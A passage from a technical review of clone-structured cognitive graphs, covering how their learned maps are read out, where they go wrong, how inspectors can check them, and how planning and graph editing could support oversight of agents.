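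The other kind is the place-field plot. Raju and colleagues define the activation of clone $i$ at step $n$ as

$$r_i(n)=P(z_n=i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_n,a_1,\ldots,a_{n-1}),$$

the probability that the agent is in that clone, given everything up to that point. They let the agent take many random walks, record its true location at each step, and average $r_i(n)$ over all the steps at each location. Plotting the averages on a plan of the room gives the clone's place field.

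Raju and colleagues warn against reading these plots as descriptions of what a clone represents. A clone responds to a sequence of observations, and the plot spreads that response over a Euclidean map. They demonstrate the problem with a model trained in a square, featureless room and tested in a wider one. In the wider room, the place fields of some clones split into two peaks, one at the old distance from the left wall and the other at the old distance from the right. On a plot, such a clone looks like it responds to distance from the walls. John O'Keefe and Neil Burgess reported the same splitting in rats in 1996.

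But when Raju and colleagues plotted the two directions of travel separately, the left peak was stronger on walks to the right and the right peak on walks to the left. The clone was responding to a wall followed by a certain number of blank steps. In the wider room, the place where that sequence ends depends on which wall the agent comes from. Averaging over both directions removes the evidence for this explanation. In his interview with Cashin-Garbutt, George adds that the word "remapping", the usual term for such changes, assumes that the cells encode locations.

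Place-field plots can also fail to show changes in the map. Raju and colleagues simulated an experiment with four connected rooms, in which they either locked one door or made all the doors one-way. When they edited the transition table to match, the model planned routes that accounted for the doors. The place fields stayed the same, whereas a drawing of the graph would have shown the locked door as a missing line.

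Raju and colleagues go further and suggest that many puzzling findings about the hippocampus "might be artifacts of Euclidean place field mapping". Their simulations support this only in part. They show that learning sequences is enough to produce such plots, but not that the plots recorded from rats arise in the same way. The narrower warning is well supported, at least for CSCGs, where anyone can compare the plot with the table. The plots still help an experimenter who knows the room spot problems. If a clone has two separate peaks in the room where it was trained, the model may have failed to distinguish two locations.

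### How much depends on the cutoff

Nikzad and colleagues measured how much the choice of lines matters. They trained models on four small grid worlds, with images of handwritten digits as observations, and turned each model into a map of places in two ways.

Both read-outs first decode a walk that was not in the training data, then use the agent's true locations to assign each clone to the place where it is most often active. The simpler read-out joins two places if any action takes any clone of one to any clone of the other with a probability above 0.01. The stricter read-out instead counts the moves between places along the decoded path and keeps a connection only if it accounts for more than 0.2% of steps, which is more than 20 times in a 10,000-step walk.

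Both read-outs found every real connection in all four worlds (recall 1.00), but their precision, the share of connections on the map that really exist, differed greatly.

| World | Places | Precision, all transitions above 0.01 | Precision, decoded path with 0.2% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 room with four digits | 16 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Maze with narrow corridors | 19 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 6-by-6 room with identical interior | 36 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
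| Two overlapping rooms | 87 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The map of the overlapping rooms has a precision of 0.16, or about five false connections for every real one. The stricter read-out produces a perfect map from the same trained model. Perfect recall alone means little, because a map that connects every place to every other also has a recall of 1.00.

The comparison probably makes the raw table look worse than it is. These precision figures use a probability cutoff of 0.01, the lowest of the five that Nikzad and colleagues list, which go up to 0.3. In a world where each action has a definite result, a well-trained model should give the right move a probability near one, so a higher cutoff would probably remove many of the false connections. The simpler read-out also takes the largest value over all actions and all clones of a place, so one badly trained row can put a false connection on the map,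 even if the model hardly uses that clone.

The stricter read-out may delete real connections in large worlds. Nikzad and colleagues report that any cutoff from about 0.1% to 0.5% of steps preserves perfect recall, because the agent crosses real connections hundreds of times and false ones only a handful of times. But as the world grows, each connection gets a smaller share of the steps. If an agent chooses among four actions at random and visits all $P$ places equally often, it crosses an average connection in $1/(2P)$ of its steps, counting both directions. That is about 3% with 16 places and 0.6% with 87. With 250 places it is 0.2%, so the cutoff would start deleting real connections in large numbers. A longer walk wouldn't help, because the cutoff is a fixed share of the steps.

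A traffic cutoff also removes real connections that were rarely used. If a door were open for only a few minutes of the walk, the model might learn that connection correctly, but the map would still leave it out.

### Noise or part of the model?

Nikzad and colleagues call the weak connections "decoding noise" and point out that the agent never takes these routes. They are right about the room, since its true layout is known and doesn't include these connections. Removing them also makes the map better for finding one's way. The model's strongest predictions agree with the cleaned map. The result it rated most likely for an action in a given place was correct 97% to 100% of the time.

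It is harder to defend as a statement about the model. The simpler read-out takes the weak connections straight from the transition table, so they are part of what the model learned. To predict an observation, the model adds up the probabilities of all paths, including those that use weak transitions.

One of the model's successes depends on the small probabilities that the pseudocount adds. George and colleagues trained a CSCG on a simulated rat that ran four laps of a track before getting a reward. The model learned a separate clone for each lap at each position, so the clean graph is a single chain through all four laps. But when the rat is on one lap, the clones for the same position on the other laps are also slightly active. Neurons recorded in the hippocampus behave much the same way. George and colleagues attribute the model's extra activity to the small probabilities, which the clean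 graph doesn't show.

Some of the false connections may be a sign of clones that are active in more than one place. Such a clone has transitions to the neighbours of each place, so assigning it to only one makes the transitions from the others look false. In the 6-by-6 room, the average clone had 83% of its activity in its main place, or 95% when clones are weighted by use. The clones with more divided activity are therefore mostly ones that the model seldom uses, and a traffic cutoff is likely to hide them.

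How faithful the picture is depends on whether weak transitions are removed from the model or only from the picture. George and colleagues finish training without a pseudocount, which removes them from the model itself, so the picture still matches it. Nikzad and colleagues apply their cutoff only to the map, so the table keeps entries that the map doesn't show. The effect of those entries could be tested by setting them to zero, rescaling the rows, and running the model on new data. If its predictions hardly changed, leaving the entries out of the picture would do little harm.

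### What a reader can tell without knowing the room

Many published figures show the true layout next to the learned graph, in matching colours. This helps readers check the graph, but it can also make them overestimate how much they could have worked out from the graph alone.

Someone who has the trained model but not the true map can still do most of the procedure. They can decode, colour and lay out the graph, and they can count traffic between clones instead of between places. If real connections carry far more traffic than false ones, as Nikzad and colleagues found, the counts should fall into two groups, and the cutoff can go in the gap between them. But checking the cutoff by calculating precision requires the true map, and Nikzad and colleagues list finding a read-out that needs no cutoff as an open problem.

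The reader also has to recognise duplicate clones, which are common. In the worlds of Nikzad and colleagues, a typical place has more than one clone. Two dots of the same colour could be two clones of one place or two places that look alike, and the reader can often tell which from the action labels. If each action leads to the same next dot from both, the model predicts the same future from either, and the reader can safely merge them. If the same action leads to different places, the dots represent different situations. This is harder to check when neighbouring places both have duplicates, because an action may lead to either copy of the next place, so the reader may have to merge the dots in several rounds.

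A reader can learn some facts about the room without a layout, from the connections between dots. In a complete 6-by-8 grid, the four dots with two neighbours are the corners, the 20 with three are the edges, and the 24 with four are the interior. The connections also show dead ends, loops, and places that every route between two areas must pass through. These facts are more trustworthy than the overall shape of the drawing, because they would stay the same if the program put the dots somewhere else.

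## Which environments has it recovered, and where is the map wrong?

The main tests of what a CSCG can learn use artificial worlds in which the experimenter knows the true layout and the observations are ready-made symbols. The model usually finds the right connections, but it sometimes uses one clone for several places that look alike and often uses several clones for one place.

### Rooms and surfaces

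George and colleagues trained a model on a 50,000-step random walk through the 48-location room with four colours. It learned the correct layout, along with a few duplicate clones. (Their model with 360 clones must belong to a different 6-by-8 room, because at 20 clones per symbol it covers 18 symbols, and this room has only four.) The task is easier than it sounds because three squares in a row can have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 colour patterns, more than the number of locations, so a short walk is often enough to tell two red squares apart.

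An empty room with a uniform floor is harder, because only the locations near the walls look distinctive. In the interior, the agent can see the same thing many times in a row, so it can tell where it is only from the moves it has made since the last wall. The model still recovered the whole layout of one such room, which was 6 by 8. George and colleagues also trained models on the observations without the actions, and those models recovered only part of the layout.

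Another experiment tested whether the graph captures a room's layout separately from what the agent observes there. The model first learned one 6-by-8 room from 10,000 steps. The agent then took only 20 steps along the edge of a second room with the same layout but different observations. The model relearned only which observation went with which node, and it found the shortest way back through squares the agent had never visited.

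A CSCG doesn't assume that its environment is flat, so it should also be able to learn closed surfaces. Raju and colleagues trained it on walks over a cube and a buckyball, which is made of pentagons and hexagons like a football. An agent that walks straight across four faces of a cube returns to its starting point, and the model has to represent this as the same place rather than a new one that looks like it. The learned graphs closed these loops correctly.

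Models can also learn graphs of solid blocks and larger floors. Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations*, used a 7-by-7-by-7 block of 343 locations and a 21-by-21 floor of 441. In the harder tests, each symbol appeared in about ten places. They let the agent choose the actions it would learn most from, and the model located the agent almost perfectly. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* used a CSCG to learn a map of 105 locations with only six tile colours.

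In these flat rooms, the agent moves north, south, east or west. When the agent instead has to turn before moving in a new direction, Raju and colleagues' 7-by-7 room has 49 × 4 = 196 combinations of location and heading, and the model learned a clone for each from 50,000 steps. In the graph, the four clones of a location form a ring, because four left turns bring the agent back to its original heading. "Forward" arrows connect each ring to those of neighbouring locations. The graph is correct, but a person who wants a floor plan has to collapse each ring into one dot.

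### Joining rooms and keeping them apart

George and colleagues also tested whether the model could combine separate experiences. They generated two 8-by-6 rooms with 15 different observations each and made them overlap at a 3-by-3 patch in the corner. Elsewhere in the first room, they placed an exact copy of the patch as a decoy. They then trained a single CSCG on two walks of 10,000 steps, one confined to each room. The model learned one connected map of the 87 locations, in which the rooms overlapped at the shared patch and the decoy remained separate.

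Merging the decoy with the patch would have caused wrong predictions, because the same step out of the merged squares would have led to different places at different times. Merging the two rooms at the patch causes no such conflict, because the exits into one room are on different sides of the patch from the exits into the other.

Two unconnected maps of the rooms would predict the observations as well as the joined map does, and George and colleagues supplied enough clones to learn both rooms separately. The pseudocount probably favours the joined map because it uses fewer clones. The joined map is correct here because the experimenters designed the rooms to overlap. If the same data came from two separate buildings with identical corners, it would be wrong.

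Raju and colleagues extended the test to four overlapping rooms arranged in a loop. The agent experienced each room separately, and the model learned all the connections between them, including the one that closes the loop. Its map correctly showed which way around the loop was shorter.

The model can learn separate maps of rooms that contain the same observations in different arrangements. George and colleagues built five 5-by-5 rooms from the same 25 observations and moved the agent between them without signaling the switch. A fully trained model used largely separate clones for each room. When they stopped training early, many clones were active in several rooms, so a partly trained model can mix up maps that further training would separate. The trained model also restored 50 of 55 corrupted symbols on a test walk, without corrupting any others.

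### Correct graphs that aren't floor plans

In these experiments the agent wandered. If it follows fixed routes, the correct graph may look nothing like the building.

George and colleagues had a simulated rat run four laps of a track to reach a reward. The track has 12 positions, and no observation marks the end of a lap. A floor plan would be a ring of 12 dots, but the model learned a chain with 48 dots between the start and the reward. The chain correctly predicts the reward after the fourth lap, whereas a ring would give the reward a probability of one quarter at the end of every lap.

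Labels such as "lap one" and "lap two" for the clones in such a chain can be wrong. Raju and colleagues trained a model on three laps and then tested it on four, with the reward after the fourth. The clones for the third lap were strongly active on both the third and the fourth.

The graph also depends on how the agent moves, so a shared corridor can appear in it twice. George and colleagues designed a maze with two routes to the same destination, which overlap for up to seven locations in the middle. They trained a model on 5,000 trips along each route. The model learned a separate chain for each route through the shared stretch, and the trips it generates never switch routes halfway. If the agent had wandered at random, its path into the corridor would not have predicted its path out, and one chain would have been enough.

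*Bridging Cognitive Maps* (2023) reports two graphs learned from the same W-shaped maze. The first is learned from exploring the maze and represents physical space. The second represents a task in which the agent has to alternate between the arms, and is learned from behaviour that follows this rule 75% of the time.

A node represents a predictive context rather than a place. A place needs several nodes if what follows there depends on the past, as on the track or in the corridor. Two places can share a node if exactly the same futures are possible from both.

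### Places that merge when they shouldn't

Sometimes places share a node even though their futures differ. When George and colleagues enlarged the room with the uniform floor from 6 by 8 to 9 by 11, the model still represented the edges well but did not distinguish a few locations in the middle. The centre of the larger room is four steps from the outermost row or column, while no square in the smaller room is more than two steps away.

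Raju and colleagues found the same pattern in square rooms with sides of 7, 9 and 11. Clones' place fields in the corners stayed the same size as the room grew. Those in the centre grew larger and those along the edges stretched, because one clone came to cover several neighbouring squares. A checkerboard floor caused more of this than a random pattern did. The colour changes at every step on a checkerboard, but it changes the same way everywhere, so it doesn't help tell one location from another.

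The model can fail to distinguish whole rooms. Raju and colleagues trained a model in two identical rooms joined by a corridor, and the same clones were active at corresponding spots in both. When they turned one room around and retrained the model with an asymmetric connection between the rooms, most clones became specific to one room. When the model also received the agent's heading as input, the clones separated fully.

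Another model was trained on a hairpin maze, in which the agent goes up one corridor and down the next. The two ends of the maze look different, and the model learned separate clones for the two directions of travel, but it used the same clones in every corridor. Errors like these are hard to notice because the graph can look tidy while showing one room or corridor where the building has several.

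### Why long identical stretches are hard to separate

To distinguish two places in the middle of a uniform stretch, the model has to carry information from the last distinctive observation through every step in between. Each step needs separate clones for the two cases, and these are useful only if the clones at the other steps also keep the cases separate.

Dedieu and colleagues give a very small example, a sequence made of "ab" and "(ab)" in random order. The best model has one clone each of *a* and *b* for use inside the parentheses, and another of each for use outside. The model has to split both letters at once. Splitting only *a* doesn't help because *b* follows in either case, and splitting only *b* doesn't help because the single *a* doesn't indicate which *b* comes next.

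EM can do this because it starts with all the clones available, but the initial signal fades quickly over a longer stretch. Suppose each symbol in the stretch has two clones, and the random starting table keeps the agent on the same one of two tracks with probability 0.6 at each step. The probability that it is on its original track after $k$ steps is

$$\frac{1+0.2^k}{2}.$$

This is 0.6 after one step, 0.52 after two, 0.504 after three and 0.50016 after five. In 10,000 visits, chance alone typically shifts a proportion near one half by about 0.005. So after three steps, the signal EM has to amplify is smaller than the noise.

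Dedieu and colleagues measured the effect of distance using longer and shorter versions of their toy machine, in which the first symbol of each stretch determines the last. Scores are in bits per symbol, averaged over ten runs.

| Symbols between first and last | Most clones per symbol | Best possible score | Standard EM | Online EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.502 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.446 |
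| 10 | 3 | 0.417 | 0.500 | 0.418 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.467 | 0.428 |

Standard EM learned the connection across a gap of four symbols but missed it across all three longer gaps, losing one bit per stretch each time. It failed even though the training set grew from 11,250 symbols for the shortest gap to 225,000 for the longest. Online EM learned the connection across ten symbols, and in some runs across 13.

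Separating two squares near the centre of a room also does little to improve the model's predictions. The observations from both are the same until the agent reaches a wall a step earlier or later than expected, and by then a random walker may have changed direction several times. Two identical rooms may be distinguishable only when the agent goes through a door. Raju and colleagues say that longer training partly solves the problem.

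The model can also merge places simply because a symbol has fewer clones than the places where it appears. An inspector should therefore check whether the model has used all of that symbol's clones before attributing the merge to EM.

### Duplicates and lucky runs

Using several clones for one place is a less harmful error, because the predictions stay the same. The graph of the uniform 6-by-8 room has some duplicate dots even though its layout is right. In the worlds of Nikzad and colleagues, a typical place has 1.5 to 1.7 clones.

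Duplicate clones can also appear alongside meaningful ones. In George and colleagues' T-shaped maze, the model learned separate clones for the shared stem, which lead to different turns. It also learned extra clones for stretches that only one route uses, and these have no meaning because they lead to the same places.

The published graphs may also make a typical training run look more successful than it is. George and colleagues' largest maze has 16 rooms in a 4-by-4 grid, connected by short bridges. The rooms use 12 symbols and the bridges a thirteenth. George and colleagues used 1,000 random restarts and obtained a model that predicted perfectly. This shows that EM can find the right graph of such a maze, but not that a single training run is likely to.

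### Different graphs, same predictions

Even perfect training can't always determine an environment's graph. An agent that can only step forward around a circular corridor of two squares, one red and one blue, sees red, blue, red, blue, and so on. It would see the same sequence in a circular corridor of four squares coloured red, blue, red and blue. The two-node graph and the four-node graph therefore predict any recording equally well.

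Different graphs can make the same predictions. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues call such graphs degenerate and count them as equally good answers, since no sequence of observations can distinguish them and most uses of the graph don't depend on the difference. One can renumber a graph's nodes, split a node into copies with the same connections, or merge such copies without changing the predictions. If the world sends the agent to a certain square, for example, the model can send it to one copy of that square 30% of the time and the other 70%, or use any other proportions.

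A hidden Markov model is identifiable if observations are enough to determine it. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves that, under certain conditions, the joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines all the transition and emission probabilities, up to the numbering of the states. One condition is that the states' emission distributions are linearly independent. A CSCG breaks this condition by design, because all the clones of an observation have the same emission distribution.

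*Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) has weaker conditions but needs far longer sequences: 214,371 consecutive observations for 48 states, by its formula. It still doesn't help with clones, because they share an emission distribution. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) applies these theorems to a new model and has to assume that every state has a different emission distribution.

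Another theorem, in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008), establishes that a hidden Markov model with $r$ states is "generically" identifiable from $2r-1$ consecutive observations, meaning for almost all possible parameter values. CSCGs can fall among the exceptions because clones share the same emission probabilities, which would almost never happen if the probabilities were picked at random. The same paper cites a result that does cover cloned HMMs, which is that the probabilities of sequences of length $2r-1$ determine the probabilities of all longer ones. Two 48-state models that assign the same probability to every sequence of 95 observations will therefore agree on sequences of any length. This guarantees only that their predictions match, and the two circular corridors show that identical predictions can come from different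 graphs.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues mention a more encouraging result, that models with more hidden states than observations are easier to learn if each state has few likely successors and the agent is unlikely to return to a state within a few steps. A room meets only the first condition. Each square has at most four neighbours, but an agent that picks among four directions at random goes straight back to its previous square a quarter of the time.

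Computational mechanics offers a clearer guarantee. The theory groups together all pasts that lead to the same predictions about the future. These groups are called causal states, and together with the transitions between them they form a model called the ε-machine (*Taxonomy of Prediction*, 2025). *Computational Mechanics* proves that no other states predict better. According to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), the ε-machine is also the unique smallest model in which the current state and the next observation determine the next state. That paper extends the theory to systems with inputs, such as a room that an agent acts on.

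For the red and blue corridor, the ε-machine has two states, whichever corridor the agent is in. For the four laps, it has a separate state for each position on each lap. So there is a well-defined best graph for prediction, and many of the CSCG graphs above come close to it. But the theory doesn't guarantee that EM will find this graph, or that it will have one node per physical place.

### How to tell a neat wrong map from a right one

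An inspector can start with the transition table. If every action in the world has one definite result, each action from a correct clone should lead to only one place. When a clone covers two places, the same action often leads from it to two different nodes, each with substantial probability. In a graph that has merged two identical rooms, every arrow inside the room may be certain, and only the arrow through the door may split. It therefore helps to check every row of the table, not only the rows for parts of the drawing that look odd.

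Duplicate clones also produce split arrows, so the inspector should first group the duplicates, using a standard method for simplifying state machines. The inspector starts by putting all clones of the same observation into one group. If an action leads from some members of a group to one group and from other members to a different group, the inspector divides them accordingly, and repeats this until no group needs dividing. For the corridor with four squares, this produces two groups, red and blue. Looking for duplicates one pair at a time would miss this, because the two red squares lead to different blue squares and the two blue squares lead to different red ones. If an arrow still splits between two groups at the end, either a clone covers several places or the environment is partly random.

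The next check is to test the map's predictions on a new walk. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues point out that this test doesn't require the true map, and that no graph can score better on average than the true one. If an action taken from a given place always has the same result, a correct model should make no errors once the agent has seen enough to locate itself. Repeated errors after that mean the map is wrong somewhere.

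A model can have high average accuracy even when its map is wrong, though. Suppose the agent goes through a door once every 200 steps, and the model has merged two rooms, so it has to guess what lies beyond the door. If it guesses right half the time and makes no other errors, its accuracy is still 99.75%.

If the inspector can record the agent's true position, the precision score of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues detects merging directly. The score is in effect clone purity, with each clone weighted by how often the model uses it. A model that completely merges two rooms of equal size scores about 0.5. Merging two squares in a room of 99 lowers the score by only about 0.01, and duplicates don't lower it at all. A model that memorised the walk, with a new clone for every step, would therefore score perfectly on that walk without having learned a map.

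A more sensitive test focuses on situations in which two places differ. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) proposes two such measures. One checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The other checks whether it distinguishes sequences that lead to different states, using the shortest continuations that are possible from one state but not the other. Long stretches in which both states look the same don't dilute these scores, so the measures suit uniform rooms.

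These measures require the true state machine, but an inspector who can control the agent can run a similar test without it. The inspector finds two different walks that end at the same clone, then performs the same long series of actions after each. If the observations differ in a world without chance, the clone covers two places. The series should lead to walls, doors and other distinctive spots, because a few steps around the centre of an empty room would not reveal a difference.

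If no series of actions reveals a difference, the inspector has to change what the agent can sense. In Raju and colleagues' work, a compass made it possible to tell identical rooms apart. In the red and blue corridor, where a compass might not help, the inspector could mark one red square and let the agent walk on. The mark reappears after two steps if the corridor has two squares, and after four if it has four.

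## What can a person learn or change by inspecting the graph?

A person who has checked the graph can use it to work out what the model will predict and where it will send the agent, and can change both by editing the graph. This works because the graph is a drawing of the transition table that the model uses to calculate its predictions and routes.

A map extracted from another kind of model may lack this property. *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (2024) builds one by grouping a trained neural network's internal codes into nodes and discarding some of the codes. If the network later activates a discarded code, that code has no position on the map. Nikzad and colleagues point out that a separate program plans routes on such a map. Deleting a connection would therefore change that program's routes but not the network's predictions.

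### Planning by passing messages

George and colleagues treat route planning as inference. The modeller fixes the clone that represents the agent's current situation and the clone or observation the agent should reach, then infers which actions probably lead from one to the other.

The calculation resembles the forward pass used in training, but with no observations to narrow down the clones. Let $m_0(u)$ be 1 for the current clone and 0 for every other. Then

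$$m_{k+1}(v)=\sum_a\sum_u m_k(u)\,T(u,a,v).$$

The message $m_k(v)$ is the probability that an agent behaving as it did in training would be in clone $v$ after $k$ steps. This probability spreads outwards from the starting clone, one connection per step. In an open 6-by-8 room, it takes 12 steps to spread from one corner to the opposite corner, so the shortest route between them has 12 steps. The program then works backwards from the goal to find the most probable path of that length and returns the actions along that path.

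This method needs a transition table with exact zeros. If the pseudocount is still in the table, every clone has a tiny probability of leading directly to every other, so the message reaches any goal in a single step. Removing the weak transitions, or ignoring those below a cutoff, fixes this. If the planner and the drawing use the same cleaned table, the drawing shows exactly the moves the planner can use.

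The drawing shows how long a route will be, but often not which route the agent will take. In the 6-by-8 room, 792 shortest routes join opposite corners. The table can break the tie, because $T(u,a,v)$ includes how often the agent took each action in training. An agent that wandered at random without bumping into walls had four choices in the interior but only three along a wall. Each step from a square beside a wall therefore has a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/4 in the interior, so the most probable routes follow the walls. In a table like that of Nikzad and colleagues, where the probabilities are conditional on the action, all 792 routes are equally probable, and the choice depends on how the programmer breaks ties.

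### Where the model places the agent

A plan also depends on where the model places the agent, and the drawing doesn't show this. The model keeps a belief, which is a probability for each clone, and updates it after every step. If $r_u(n-1)$ is the belief in clone $u$ before the latest action, the new belief in each clone $v$ of the current observation is

$$r_v(n)=\frac{1}{Z_n}\sum_u r_u(n-1)\,T(u,a_{n-1},v),$$

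where $Z_n$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Every clone of any other observation gets zero. A program can display the belief by shading each dot according to its probability.

George and colleagues plotted the belief over time in their model of two overlapping rooms, where a decoy looks exactly like the patch the rooms share. The agent started inside the patch, and during the time it stayed there, the clones for both the patch and the decoy were active. The ambiguity disappeared as soon as it stepped outside. When the agent later returned to the patch and repeated its first path, the observations were the same, but only the patch's clones were active. The graph was the same on both visits, so only the belief shows that the model was uncertain during the first visit.

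This uncertainty can affect behaviour, as *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* shows with a T-shaped maze. The reward is behind a door in one of the two arms, and choosing the wrong arm ends the trial. A coloured cue shows which arm is correct, but the agent starts facing away from it. When the agent planned only to reach the goal, it usually chose an arm without looking at the cue, and it succeeded in 56.75% of 400 trials. When it also planned to gain information, it turned round, looked at the cue and succeeded every time.

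Both planners used a CSCG as their map, so the failures came from the planning method, not a missing connection in the graph. A person reading the graph could see that the cue matters, but not whether the agent would look at it.

An agent with a perfect map can still be wrong about where it is. In a CSCG, an overseer who knows the agent's real location can check for this error by comparing that location with the shaded dots. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar failure in a neural network called TaxiGPT, where interference between internal representations can lead the network to apply correct knowledge of its environment to the wrong situation.

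### Removing a connection

If a route is blocked, a person can edit the CSCG's graph, and the planner will then find a way around. Raju and colleagues consider this a striking advantage of CSCGs. They contrast it with the Tolman-Eichenbaum machine, another model of the hippocampus, which has no graph of the environment to edit.

The clearest example is the paper's simulation with four connected rooms. Editing the table to represent locked or one-way doors changed the model's routes but not its place fields. The simulation imitates an experiment in which, according to the paper, rats also changed their routes when doors were locked, while their place fields stayed the same. The experimenters found this puzzling and argued that place cells do not encode how places connect.

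A clone responds to the sequence of observations leading up to a place. Locking a door doesn't change how anything looks, and it removes only a few of the many sequences that lead to each place. The clone's place field averages over all these sequences, so the change is too small to see. The model represents location in the clones' activity and layout in the connections between them. The simulation doesn't test whether the model would discover a locked door by itself, because the researchers made the change for it.

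An edit like this is simple only if each place has exactly one clone. If two neighbouring places have two clones each, up to four arrows lead from one place to the other, and the editor has to remove all of them or the planner will send the agent through those that remain. If the model has merged two identical rooms, removing the connection through a door in one room also removes it in the other.

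Further training can also interfere with the edit. EM multiplies by a transition's current probability when it calculates the expected count, so a transition set to zero stays at zero, and the model can't relearn the connection if the door opens again. Adding a pseudocount makes relearning possible, but if the training data still include old walks through the door, training will probably also restore the connection that the editor removed.

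### Using the graph in a new room

In their transfer experiment, George and colleagues kept the old room's transition table fixed, reset the emission matrix so that every clone was equally likely to produce any observation, and used EM to relearn the emissions in a new room. After only 20 steps there, the model could plan a way back. Decoding the walk gave the same clones as the same walk in the old room. The model could plan a path through the unvisited squares but couldn't predict what the agent would see there.

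The model treats the middle of the new room as open only because the middle of the old room was. If the new room has a pillar there, the graph contains false connections, and someone who knows about the pillar could remove them before the agent sets off. Otherwise, the agent discovers the mistake when a planned move fails. George and colleagues tested this by placing obstacles in the agent's way. The agent followed its first plan until it hit an obstacle, then replanned from there and reached the target by another route.

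Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues (2023), in *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning*, call a reusable transition table a schema. They tested it on a game in which an agent collects rewards on a 4-by-4 grid. Each square has its own symbol, and the symbols change places after every episode of 100 steps. The CSCG learned the grid perfectly in nine episodes, and after that it only had to relearn which symbol was where. Once it had explored the grid in an episode, it took the shortest routes to later rewards. A neural network designed for such tasks, the episodic planning network, needed more than 10 million episodes to reach its best performance. The comparison somewhat favors the CSCG, because the researchers programmed its exploration by hand, while the network had to learn how to explore.

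Sharing a schema also makes editing riskier. If a model uses one transition table for many rooms, removing a connection from the table changes the model's routes in all of them. To block a path in only one room, an editor first has to give that room its own copy of the table.

### Correcting what the agent observes

A CSCG can also use its graph to correct errors in its observations. George and colleagues tested this with their model of five rooms that share the same 25 symbols, corrupting about a fifth of the symbols on a test walk. They also changed the emission matrix so that each clone produced its own symbol with probability 0.8 and each of the 24 wrong symbols with probability of about 0.008. The model therefore treats a surprising symbol as correct only if the agent could plausibly have reached a place where that symbol belongs.

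The model restored 50 of 55 corrupted symbols in the rooms and 46 of 54 in a set of five mazes, without changing any correct ones in either. It used only past observations, so it could make the corrections while the agent was still walking.

The same mechanism could hide a real change. If somebody repainted one square, the model would probably treat the new colour as an error each time and replace it with the old one. An overseer could watch for this by recording where corrections happen, because a repainted square would produce a correction at the same node on every visit, while random sensor errors should be scattered across the graph.

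### What the graph leaves out

Neither the graph nor the table shows what a symbol means. A dot may be labeled 17, but a reader has to look at the original input to find out whether 17 stands for a red tile or a doorway. Similarly, a reader can work out that action 2 reverses action 0, but not which direction either one stands for.

The graph doesn't contain the agent's goal either, so the same graph could guide an agent to a charging station or to a room it's supposed to stay out of. To turn a CSCG into a complete agent, *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference* had to add a table of preferred states, which a standard CSCG doesn't have.

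Even when the graph represents a task, it can be hard to see which part matters. *Bridging Cognitive Maps* includes a CSCG trained on a rule for alternating between the arms of a maze. Four states are enough to represent the rule, but the graph has many more, because the model also learned other paths that the agent might have taken during training. A reader could not identify the relevant states from the graph alone, so the figure colours the ones that were active when the agent followed the rule.

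### Uses for oversight

An accurate CSCG could make it easier for someone overseeing an AI system to foresee its plans and to find and correct its false beliefs. An overseer who knows the agent's goal, current belief and planning method can foresee a plan without drawing the graph, by running the planner before the agent moves and reading the planned actions. Many neural world models also allow this, so foreseeing plans is not a special advantage of CSCGs.

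The drawing is more useful for finding mistakes that nobody suspects. An overseer won't think to ask whether the model connects two distant rooms, but a long line across the drawing might reveal that it does. The overseer can then correct the mistake by deleting that connection from the table, without retraining the model.

These uses are mostly untested. The experiments above show that the edits and planning work in simulated worlds, but the researchers designed those worlds and already knew the correct maps, so they never had to discover an error in an unfamiliar graph. Nikzad and colleagues, who learn their maps from images, leave connecting the map to a planning system for future work.

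There also seems to be no study in which people who didn't know the environment used a CSCG's graph to answer questions about it. The closest evidence comes from studies of other diagrams. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, asked eight experienced players of strategy games to predict what would happen next in a game between AI agents. With a causal graph, they got all eight answers right. Without it, they got four of eight, although they could look back at earlier states of the game and see which features had mattered most.

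This is encouraging, but the study was very small and the task was different. The nodes had familiar meanings, such as the number of soldiers of a certain type, and an arrow meant that having more of one thing affected another. The graph approximated the agents' behaviour, but the agents did not use it to make decisions. Even with familiar labels, one expert had trouble understanding a loop between two nodes until the experimenter explained it.

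Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, tested graphs that look more like a CSCG's. Each node represented a simplified situation, and the arrows showed how an agent moved from one to the next. Twenty people used these graphs to answer questions about a team of agents, such as which agents could do a task and whether one task had to come before another. They got an average of 3.1 out of 6 right. With a more compact diagram they got 4.25, but that version also came with a table of tasks and a list of ordering rules, which may explain some of the improvement. They rated the two versions about equally on six of seven measures, including how well they understood them. Asking people whether a CSCG's graph is clear would therefore be a poor way to find out whether they can use it.

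To test directly whether people can learn from the graph and correct it, researchers could plant one false connection in the graph of a world that the participants have never seen. Participants would have to find the connection, predict the agent's route to a given goal, and remove the connection without disrupting other routes. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) offers a possible design. The study randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, and asked them to identify what had caused an agent to act unexpectedly. A test of CSCGs would also need a group that could query the table and run the planner but couldn't see the drawing. Otherwise, good results might be due to the table alone.

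## Do other models trained on the same small worlds turn out as readable?

Training other models on the same small worlds can help show whether CSCGs' graphs are clear because of the model or because the worlds are simple. Several groups have trained neural networks on the worlds used for CSCGs, or on similar ones. The networks usually predict just as well, but whether a map can be recovered from them depends on their design, their training data and the method used to look for it.

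### Mice and models on the same two tracks

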